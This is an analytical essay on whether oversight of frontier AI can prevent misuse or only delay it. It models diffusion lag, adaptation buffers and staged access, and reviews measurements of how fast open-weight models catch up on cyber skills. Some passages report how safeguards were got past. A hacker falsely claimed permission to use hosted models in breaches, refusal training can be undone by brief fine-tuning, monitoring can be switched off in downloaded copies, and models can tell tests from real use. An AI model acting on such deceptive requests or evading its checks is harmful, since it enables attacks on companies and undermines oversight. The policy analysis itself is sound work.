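# Can oversight of frontier AI prevent misuse, or only delay it?

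## The argument that oversight can only buy time

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build them and the governments that regulate those companies try to keep the models from causing harm by building in safeguards, limiting access, testing for dangerous abilities and writing rules for developers. Critics often argue that this oversight can delay misuse but cannot prevent it. They say that cheap, freely downloadable models will soon be able to do whatever restricted models can do this year, and that anyone who wants to break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen will use the downloadable ones instead.

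The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier" for AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. A model therefore stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though its capabilities are as dangerous as before.

### Models, oversight and misuse

What anyone can do about a dangerous model depends largely on who holds its weights, the numbers (also called parameters) that it acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. In the middle, people can use the model through an app or through an interface that lets their own programs send requests, and they can sometimes train it further for a special purpose. At the open end, the developer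 publishes the weights, and occasionally the training code and data as well. The important distinction is between hosted models, which users reach only through a service run by the developer or another provider, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

Whoever runs the service for a hosted model can watch how people use it and turn it off, so a government can force a shutdown in a way it could not with an open-weight model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*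 (2026) reported that both were off within about a day and that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

The first of three kinds of oversight, safeguards and access rules, makes a particular model harder to misuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate classifier programs that check requests and answers, and verify users before giving them the more sensitive abilities. Some practise staged access, in which vetted users such as network defenders get a capable model before everyone else. The Forum acknowledges that a developer cannot remove everything an attacker might use, since the biology that could help someone modify a pathogen also helps someone design a vaccine. It also acknowledges that further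 training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo this refusal training.

Safety tests help establish which models need safeguards. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as building a working cyberattack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI staff compare models' answers with those of people with PhDs in biology or chemistry, have models attack a mock network called a cyber range, and study whether novices do better laboratory work with a model's help. A test doesn't protect anyone by itself, but under the companies' own safety frameworks, a developer whose model crosses a set threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with a biological weapon, has to add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

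The obligation to do any of this comes from laws and company commitments. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks setting out such commitments in 2025. When they wrote, in February 2026, most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. The order of 12 June was also law, but blunter than these measures.

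The argument that oversight can only buy time concerns misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI model to do harm. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, is a separate danger. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates the two because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. She also distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time, and a government can keep pursuing it year after year by monitoring the few largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target means keeping a particular level of ability from spreading, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. Keeping AI out of the hands of attackers requires a fixed-capability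 target, which gets harder to maintain over time.

### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in the models of a few well-funded developers.
2. The cost of reproducing any fixed ability then falls, and the ability spreads.
3. An oversight mechanism binds only the people and companies subject to it.
4. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.
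5. Safety tests and rules change more slowly than models do.

Conclusion: oversight postpones misuse but does not prevent it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, derive both the early concentration and the later spread from one mathematical model. An investment of *i* dollars buys *h(i)* computing operations, and a training algorithm turns those operations into a performance of *a(h(i))*. Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so a fixed investment buys more performance each year (the "performance effect") and a fixed level of performance costs less each year (the "access effect"). If a dangerous ability appears once performance passes some threshold, the biggest investor crosses it first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last. By the time the individual reaches the threshold,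 the biggest investor is well beyond it.

The figures they collect suggest how fast the cost of a given capability falls. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for that result every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while AI chips doubled in performance per dollar roughly every two years. Together, those rates cut the cost by a factor of about three and a half a year, close to what the two ImageNet prices imply. The comparison for language models is rougher. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

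Dangerous capabilities do not always appear first among the developers that spend the most. AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues point out that similar tools could matter for biological weapons. Developers can also overlook a dangerous ability in their own models, and an ordinary user may be the first to discover it. In either case, oversight of the largest developers does not even delay misuse.

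Dangerous capabilities can also spread before individuals can afford a training run, because it takes only one developer who can afford it and publishes the weights. Anthropic has more reason than most to believe in restriction, but it too expects such capabilities to spread. In April 2026 it gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. It warned at the launch that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". By June, Anthropic was predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

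Each developer and its government decide whether its models have safeguards. The order of 12 June cut off every customer's access to two of Anthropic's models but did not restrict what Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, could publish. Safeguards also vary in strength among hosted models. AISI found a way past those of every system it tested, but some took its experts many hours and others failed against basic, widely available methods. An attacker needs only the least protected model that can do the job, so strict safeguards on one model prevent less misuse as less protected models catch up in capability.

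Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the model down, which Bengio and colleagues note is a real barrier to casual users. But the sites cannot delete the copies on private computers, and the developer cannot force a fix onto those copies. Whoever runs a copy can also use cheap techniques to remove its trained refusals, and can switch off any separate monitoring program.

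The premise that tests and rules are slow has weaker support than the argument's other premises. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which abilities change fast but evidence of harm accumulates slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, and one that waits may act too late. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. These problems mean that an oversight mechanism can fail while only a few actors have the dangerous ability, though they don't prove that rules must always lag behind.

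The argument holds even without the last premise. If an ability becomes cheap to develop, someone not bound by the rules can then publish it, and nobody can take it back, then oversight of any one model works only for a limited time, however good the tests are. Slow tests make that time shorter.

### Uren and the Five Eyes call to action

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, made this argument in Lawfare, a security and law publication. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) responds to a call to action issued on 22 June by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Uren's reading, the agencies believe that nobody can confine powerful hacking abilities to benign users any longer: "the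 genie is out of the bottle".

NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) does not argue that oversight can only buy time, and it contains nothing about open-weight models or limiting access. Its signatories expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They ask the leaders of organisations to expose fewer systems, install security updates faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, tighten control over who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for breaches. They also want defenders to use AI themselves. A government could endorse all of these measures and still restrict the strongest models. The statement does support the worry about pace, since it warns that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

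As evidence that abilities spread, Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from late January 2026. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, hosted models that were then six to nine weeks old, but it was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. As evidence that safeguards are weak, Uren cites a case that the security firm OALABS Research reconstructed from a hacker's working files. The hacker, who had little evident skill, used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren's explanation is that requests for criminal hacking and legitimate security testing can look identical, since only the user's intent separates the two.

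This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models let some misuse through, but weaker evidence about open weights, because the hacker did not use an open-weight model. Uren thinks the hacker could have done as well with a downloaded model such as Qwen 3.6, but the files could not show that.

Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Uren argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private systems, to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Part of that forecast has already come true. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new cyber ranges.

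### The missing premise

If all five premises are true, they establish that, for any given ability and any given mechanism, people outside the mechanism's reach will eventually have the ability. To conclude that oversight achieves nothing lasting requires a sixth premise, that an attacker who gets the ability later can do as much harm with it as he could have done at the start. The five premises concern only who has the ability, but whether an attack succeeds also depends on the condition of the target.

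Even a restriction that only delays criminals' access to a model can give lasting protection. Suppose a restricted model can find a flaw in a widely used program, and the program's vendor gets the model six months before criminals get an equally capable one. If the vendor finds and fixes the flaw in that time, and users install the fix, criminals can no longer use their model to exploit it.

Project Glasswing rests on this possibility, and Anthropic hopes it will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders". It had not done so by June 2026. The first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, and Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws was the bottleneck.

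In other fields the sixth premise may hold. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biotechnology could greatly favour the attacker, because even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. Defenders could then lose despite having a head start and a better model. So the premise is an empirical claim that has to be assessed separately for each kind of attack. It is also true wherever nobody uses the delay.

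The delay can also repeat. The largest developers keep improving their models while older abilities spread, so only a few actors have each new ability at first. Defenders with the newest models can stay ahead of attackers who have last year's, which protects people for as long as defenders keep renewing that lead. Pilz and colleagues argue that this protection ends when models approach a ceiling beyond which further improvement has little practical use, and the followers catch up.

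Uren does not assert the sixth premise, and the advice to tighten cybersecurity makes sense only if defences can hold. But the article gives no reason to drop restrictions in the meantime, and a lead of some months is worth having if the repairs take months. To conclude that an "unwinnable" fight is "not worth fighting", one would have to show that the drawbacks of restriction outweigh the benefit of the time gained.

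People who take the spread of dangerous abilities seriously have proposed three policies in response. The first is to use the delay to adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urges this as a complement to controls on the models themselves, and Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". The second is permanent restriction. Its advocates argue that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, and they would track advanced chips and lock down the weights of dangerous models to try to bring everyone under the rules. The third, favoured by the security researcher Joshua Saxe and others, is to release capable models widely so that defenders benefit. Their precedent is the automated bug-finding programs that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. These programs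 were free to both attackers and defenders for years and became core tools of defence.

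## What a delay is worth

To decide whether to use a delay, try to make it permanent or do without it, a government needs to measure what the delay achieves. A simple measure is the chance that at least one attack of a given kind succeeds within a set period. It can be used to compare a temporary restriction with a lasting defence.

### Delay and durable protection

Take one kind of attack, say a novice using an AI model to shut down a regional power grid. Its yearly hazard, *h*, is the rate at which such attacks succeed, so *h* = 0.20 means one success every five years on average. If one attack makes the next neither more nor less likely, the probability of at least one success over several years is

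P = 1 − exp(−Σ*h*),

where Σ*h* is the sum of the yearly hazards and exp is the exponential function. A single year at *h* = 0.20 gives P = 18%, slightly under 20% because a bad year can contain more than one attack.

An oversight mechanism delays misuse if it keeps *h* low until the dangerous ability becomes widely available, and *h* then rises to what it would have been without the mechanism. It provides durable protection if it keeps *h* low even after the ability has spread.

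Suppose, as an invented example, that the hazard is 0.20 a year once anyone can get a capable enough model. A restriction lowers the hazard to 0.02 rather than zero for one year, because a few attackers still get through. A defence, such as rebuilt control software for the grid, lowers the hazard to 0.04 from the day engineers finish installing it.

| What happens | Sum of yearly hazards | Chance of a successful attack within ten years |
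|---|---|---|
| No delay, no defence | 10 × 0.20 = 2.00 | 86% |
| One-year delay, no defence | 0.02 + 9 × 0.20 = 1.82 | 84% |
| No delay, defence finished a year after the ability spreads | 0.20 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.56 | 43% |
| One-year delay, defence finished a year after the ability spreads | 0.02 + 0.20 + 8 × 0.04 = 0.54 | 42% |
| One-year delay, defence finished during the delay | 0.02 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.38 | 32% |

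The delay alone hardly changes the ten-year risk. Most of the fall from 86% to 32% comes from the defence, which engineers might have built in the same year even if everyone had got the model at once. The fair comparison is therefore between 43%, the risk with the defence but no restriction, and 32%, the risk with both.

With the defence, the delay raises the chance of escaping attack altogether from 57% to 68%. That gain of 11 percentage points is about four times what the delay achieves without a defence, when the chance starts at only 14%. In both cases the delay removes 0.18 from the sum of the hazards, which multiplies the chance of escaping attack by about 1.2, so the gain is larger when the chance is already higher. The same restriction is therefore worth more to a society that is also repairing its systems.

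A lower annual hazard keeps the risk of a successful attack low for longer, but not indefinitely. Fifty years at *h* = 0.04 give the same cumulative hazard, 2.0, as ten years at 0.20, so the chance of a successful attack is again 86%. To keep the risk low over generations, defenders would have to keep reducing the hazard.

The formula counts only whether an attack succeeds, which suits catastrophes better than everyday crime. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the expected number of attacks is more informative, and this is the sum in the middle column. The formula also leaves out how much damage an attack does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* distinguishes between avoidance, which makes misuse harder or costlier to attempt, defence, which makes attempts fail, and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. Avoidance and defence lower *h*. A remedy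 such as a hospital's backup generator does not, but it may save the patients. Bengio and colleagues expect risk management to miss some incidents, so they count the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them as part of resilience.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

In April 2025, Toner accepted that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that nobody could yet reliably stop them. But she rejected the conclusion that only a strict and indefinite nonproliferation regime could manage the danger.

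Her reason was that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any earlier model falls. She estimated that a task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

The cost of building frontier AI rises over time while the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls, so the same policy tool can work for one target and fail for the other. Toner gives the example of export controls on chips, which are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. She compares the fixed-capability case to a world in which building a bomb takes less and less uranium.

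She complained that many advocates of open models stop after arguing that restriction is hopeless, although that doesn't make the attacks any less dangerous. She proposed treating the gap between frontier models and freely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, or pay for defensive software that uses the best models before attackers have equivalents. They could also plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Much of this work needs no AI. She offered the list as a sketch, since she does not specialize in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

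Limited restrictions lengthen a buffer by delaying its end, which is why Toner favours the custom of keeping the newest models private for some months or years. Better forecasting also lengthens it, by making it start earlier. She thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun by April 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its research assistant, Deep Research, was close to giving them meaningful help. A buffer that starts with a forecast can be longer than the diffusion lag, which starts only when a restricted model has the ability.

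Toner accepts that the strategy could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, amid economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and perhaps a loss of control over AI systems, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat might defeat the strategy if the buffer is too short or infrastructure operators find their systems too hard to overhaul. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The diffusion lag would then be zero, because no restricted model would have had that ability first.

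### Finishing before the ability spreads

The buffer is long enough if

R + D ≤ L.

L is the diffusion lag. R is the time from the ability's first appearance until people who can act on the threat recognise it, and D is the time they then need to choose and deploy a defence. If R + D is larger than L, attackers have the ability for a period of R + D − L before the defence is in place. In the example above, L was one year, so defenders who took two years left the grid exposed for one year, and the chance of a successful attack rose from 32% to 42%.

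*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* breaks the work into a cycle of three steps: assess the risk, choose a response, then implement it and measure whether it works. R covers the first step and D covers the other two. Either can be very long. For example, decades passed between general understanding of the harm from smoking and the measures that reduced it. But R can be negative if a forecast is good enough for the work to start before any model has the ability. The paper cites two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread.

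Security engineers have long reasoned this way about burglars and intruders. Winn Schwartau, a writer on security, describes a jewellery store whose alarm and police response together take 121 seconds. The robbers have two minutes if the shop window breaks at once, but the police arrive before they have finished if it takes more than 121 seconds to break.

The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same principle in its handbook on guarding nuclear sites. It assumes that an intruder can eventually defeat any barrier, and that barriers exist to give guards time to respond. It adds that only the delay after the intruder is first detected helps the guards. For AI, this means that restricting a model doesn't help people adapt to a dangerous ability until someone notices it, although the restriction may still be preventing attacks.

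Noticing an attack is not enough either if nobody is ready to respond. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked it and told ground control that he was heading for Geneva, so the authorities knew at once. But the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, so it could not escort the plane, which landed at 6:02. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) uses the case to introduce a study of timing in computer break-ins. In the 150 incidents for which a public database gave exact figures, victims took an average of 198 days to discover the intrusion, and only a third discovered it within 60 days. The thieves were probably much quicker. The database gave an exact time for the removal of data in only five incidents, and the longest was two months. That is too few for an estimate, but they fit a pattern in which discovering the intrusion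 takes up most of the available time.

Sometimes the deadline falls before the dangerous ability exists. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that before anyone builds a large quantum computer, organisations must replace the encryption it will break. They must do it sooner if the information has to stay secret for a long time, since a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them later. In such cases R + D has to fit into a period shorter than L.

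### Who has to wait

So far L has been a single number, but a restriction delays some people much longer than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each group its own rate, λ, of finding an adequate substitute for a restricted model. The chance that a group has a substitute after *t* years is 1 − exp(−λ*t*), the same formula as for attacks. A state agency or an organised criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model, but many defenders can do none of these.

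In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ, the yearly rate at which a group obtains a substitute for the restricted model, is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The attackers wait 1.05 years on average and the defenders 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders, so the restriction gives an advantage to the people it was meant to hinder. In the extreme case, where a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding the model doesn't hinder that state and may deprive defenders of a tool.

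CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, makes this objection to restrictions in cybersecurity, arguing that at best they delay determined hackers and at worst they leave defenders worse off. The worst case is possible, but it depends on how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. Commey also works through the opposite case, with λ at 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release then adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders, measured after one year. If the model helps attackers five times as much as defenders, release can favour the attackers even when they find substitutes faster.

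The objection also applies only to capable attackers. Opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easily available but would not steal one, have almost no substitutes, so a restriction keeps nearly all of the capability from them. L may be close to zero for an intelligence service and more than a year for an amateur, so how much a restriction achieves depends on which kind of attacker would do the harm.

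For staged access, Commey turns the condition R + D ≤ L into a probability. Selected defenders get the model first and put their protection in place at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the developer releases the model to everyone after τ years. The chance that a defender finishes before both the attackers and the release is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With the baseline values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, defenders need about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, the same head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Lengthening the head start hardly helps, because even an unlimited one would succeed in only one case in nine. In Commey's words, "calendar time can conceal a nearly empty window". The real odds are probably worse, since the calculation leaves out fixes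 that don't work and defenders who leak the model.

Restricting a model to a few defenders can also slow the defence. In the power grid example, suppose a small vetted group needs two years to protect the grid, while a larger group with an openly released model would need nine months. The chance of a successful attack within ten years is then 42% with the restricted model and 41% with the open one. The year of lower hazard no longer makes up for the slower work.

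Commey compares four policies, accounting for these effects, the benefits of access and the impossibility of recalling published weights. In the baseline, a head start for defenders followed by release with safeguards ranks slightly above immediate release with safeguards, and both rank well above permanent control. But the ranking depends on assumed inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards came first in 44%, the head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. Permanent control came first in only 8% of combinations when the input ranges were narrower, and in 32% when they were wider. These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. The model is more useful for identifying what a government would have to measure, above all how fast defenders deploy and how fast each kind of attacker finds a substitute.

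### Several threats at once

Meeting the condition for one threat is easier than for a stream of them. If a new dangerous ability appears every 4 months and society needs 18 months to recognise and answer each one, there will be an average of 18/4, or 4.5, unanswered threats at any time. This follows from Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, which multiplies the arrival rate by the time each threat stays unanswered. If a new ability appeared once a year, the average would be 1.5.

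If the diffusion lag is 12 months, each ability spreads 6 months before its defence is ready, so an average of 1.5 threats are available to attackers with no defence ready at any time. At a hazard of 0.20 a year each, they add 0.30 a year in total. The hazard never falls to the level it would reach after a single problem was solved, because new gaps open about as often as old ones close.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that 18 months are enough however many threats are open. The same engineers, laboratories and officials may have to deal with all of them. If they can work on only three responses at a time, they complete two a year. If three new threats arrive each year, five are waiting after five years, and a new one waits two and a half years before anyone starts on it. R + D has then grown from a year and a half to about four years, although no single defence has become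 harder to build. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* also describes the danger of challenges arriving faster than society can implement solutions.

AI might speed up the responses too. If it halved both the interval between threats and the time needed to answer each one, the average number of open threats would stay at 4.5. The diffusion lag would still have to be long enough for each response, and AI would have to speed up every step, including the slow ones. Aspen Digital (2026) reports that this did not happen in cybersecurity in the first months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The new frontier models found software flaws faster and in greater numbers, but repairs did not speed up to match. The queue grows when discoveries increase and the capacity for repair does not. One way to shorten it is to use defences that answer many threats at once, such as the vaccines against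 whole families of viruses that Toner mentions.

### Hard cases

A temporary restriction can prevent a form of misuse completely if the danger passes before the restriction ends. Suppose a model can break into an obsolete control system. If the last operator replaces that system before criminals get an equivalent model, they can never carry out the attack. The lasting protection comes from replacing the system, even if the operator did so for reasons unrelated to AI. Delay also helps when a danger is tied to a date. A tool for deceiving voters in one election does much less harm to that election if it becomes available the week after.

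Repeated delays are harder to classify. Suppose that better models would raise the hazard by 0.02 each year, from 0.02 in the first year to 0.20 in the tenth. The yearly hazards sum to 1.10, and the chance of at least one successful attack is 67%. If a restriction always keeps attackers one year behind, the hazard rises from zero to 0.18 instead, which lowers the sum to 0.90 and the chance to 59%. The ten successive delays reduce the total by 0.20, the hazard of the final year. They do not add up to ten years of safety, because together they only make the same rise in hazard happen one year later.

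That result holds only if the hazard depends on the attackers' abilities alone. If it depends instead on the gap between attackers and defenders, defenders can keep it low by maintaining a steady lead. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Which of the two applies to an attack matters more than how many times the delay is repeated.

A delay can also do harm by making defenders complacent. Suppose they would start work at once under open release, but under a restriction would wait until the ability spreads. A year's delay then lowers the risk to the power grid only from 43% to 42%. If the restriction leads them to finish more than about thirteen and a half months later, the grid is less safe than it would have been under immediate release. A year without attacks makes waiting tempting. The IAEA warns operators of nuclear sites that the absence of attacks does not prove that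 their defences have deterred anyone. Potential attackers may not have the means yet.

When a harm cannot be undone, the first attack matters far more than the average number of attacks. After an ordinary computer crime, a company can restore its files, learn how the intruder got in and close the gap. Nobody can plan to learn that way from an engineered pandemic. Defenders have to recognise the threat from forecasts and tests, and have the defence in place before the first attack. A delay is then worth more, even if defenders are not sure they will finish in time, because a government can release a restricted model later but cannot withdraw published weights. Commey counts this irreversibility as a separate disadvantage of open release, but points out that restriction can also cause permanent losses, for example if the company that controls access is compromised or if political interests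 capture it.

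## How quickly restricted capabilities spread

Whether defenders have enough time depends on the diffusion lag, L. The examples so far used invented values for L, but several groups have measured it since 2025. In most of their recent results on cyberattack skills, the best open-weight models take four to seven months to match what the best hosted models could do.

### Routes

As training costs fall, more developers can reach existing capabilities, and the leading companies can build more capable models. The leaders pull further ahead by spending more. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' investment in computing grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. The leaders also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2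 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4. Unpublished improvements reach other companies through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

Cheaper training alone would spread capabilities slowly. If costs fall by a factor of 3.5 each year, as they did for image recognition, a model that cost $100 million to train would still cost about $8 million two years later, and the cost would take more than seven years to fall to $10,000. Capabilities spread faster when a company that can afford the training publishes the model's weights.

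A company that catches up with the leader may need far less computing than the leader did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's general index of ability, against 150 for GPT-5. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every nine months, the rate estimated for image recognition, Moonshot should have needed only about a third less computing. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if OpenAI used only a third as much computing as estimated, most of the reduction must have another explanation. Algorithms may improve faster for language models than for image recognition, or Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models.

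Developers can copy capabilities from a stronger hosted model through distillation. A developer sends the model many questions, then trains its own model to reproduce the answers, including worked solutions to hard problems. This lets it skip much of the leader's trial and error. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so staged access largely prevents it while only trusted users have the model. Once a company sells the model to everyone, it has to look for suspicious bulk use and close the accounts responsible.

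A developer can also improve a model it already has by training it further on one kind of work, such as finding flaws in software, which costs much less than training a large base model from scratch. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese companies were doing this to make their open-weight models better at cyber tasks. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, credits the gains of GLM-5.3 to further training alone. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat the hosted models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known software flaws. The best models are already close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym, so a lead there means little. Both hosted models were ahead on ExploitBench, a harder benchmark that requires working attacks on real flaws. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further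 too, so its abilities on release day are a minimum.

Attackers only need to run a model, not train one, and the hardware for running models is also getting cheaper. Some of the largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters and need server chips, which attackers can rent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. Toner had estimated that it would take a couple of years.

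Someone who steals a model's weights can skip all of these steps. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups might break into a developer's network and copy them. The measurements below would not reveal such a theft, because they count only models that developers publish.

### Measurements

The most detailed measurement for cyberattacks is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks that test skills such as attacking websites, breaking codes or working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes)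 per attempt. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, hosted models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and starts with the intruder already inside the network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of cyber ability.

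Together these tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's similar internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had given 6 to 10 months. AISI puts more weight on the narrow tasks, because it has more of them and because a model may stall on the network when it plans poorly over the long term, even if its hacking skills are strong enough. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a compatible judgement, finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

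The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, reached a similar figure with a different method. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Open-weight models trailed hosted ones by about 5.7 months.

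Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into an index, which it uses to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, it found an average lag of 3 months in general ability. Its figure for early 2026 was 4 months. The lag is longer on its cyber index, which draws on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can build a working attack. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

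These averages might not apply to a sudden leap. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the leap that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in building working attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight developers had only kept their usual distance behind the trend, they would have needed about a year to match Mythos Preview.

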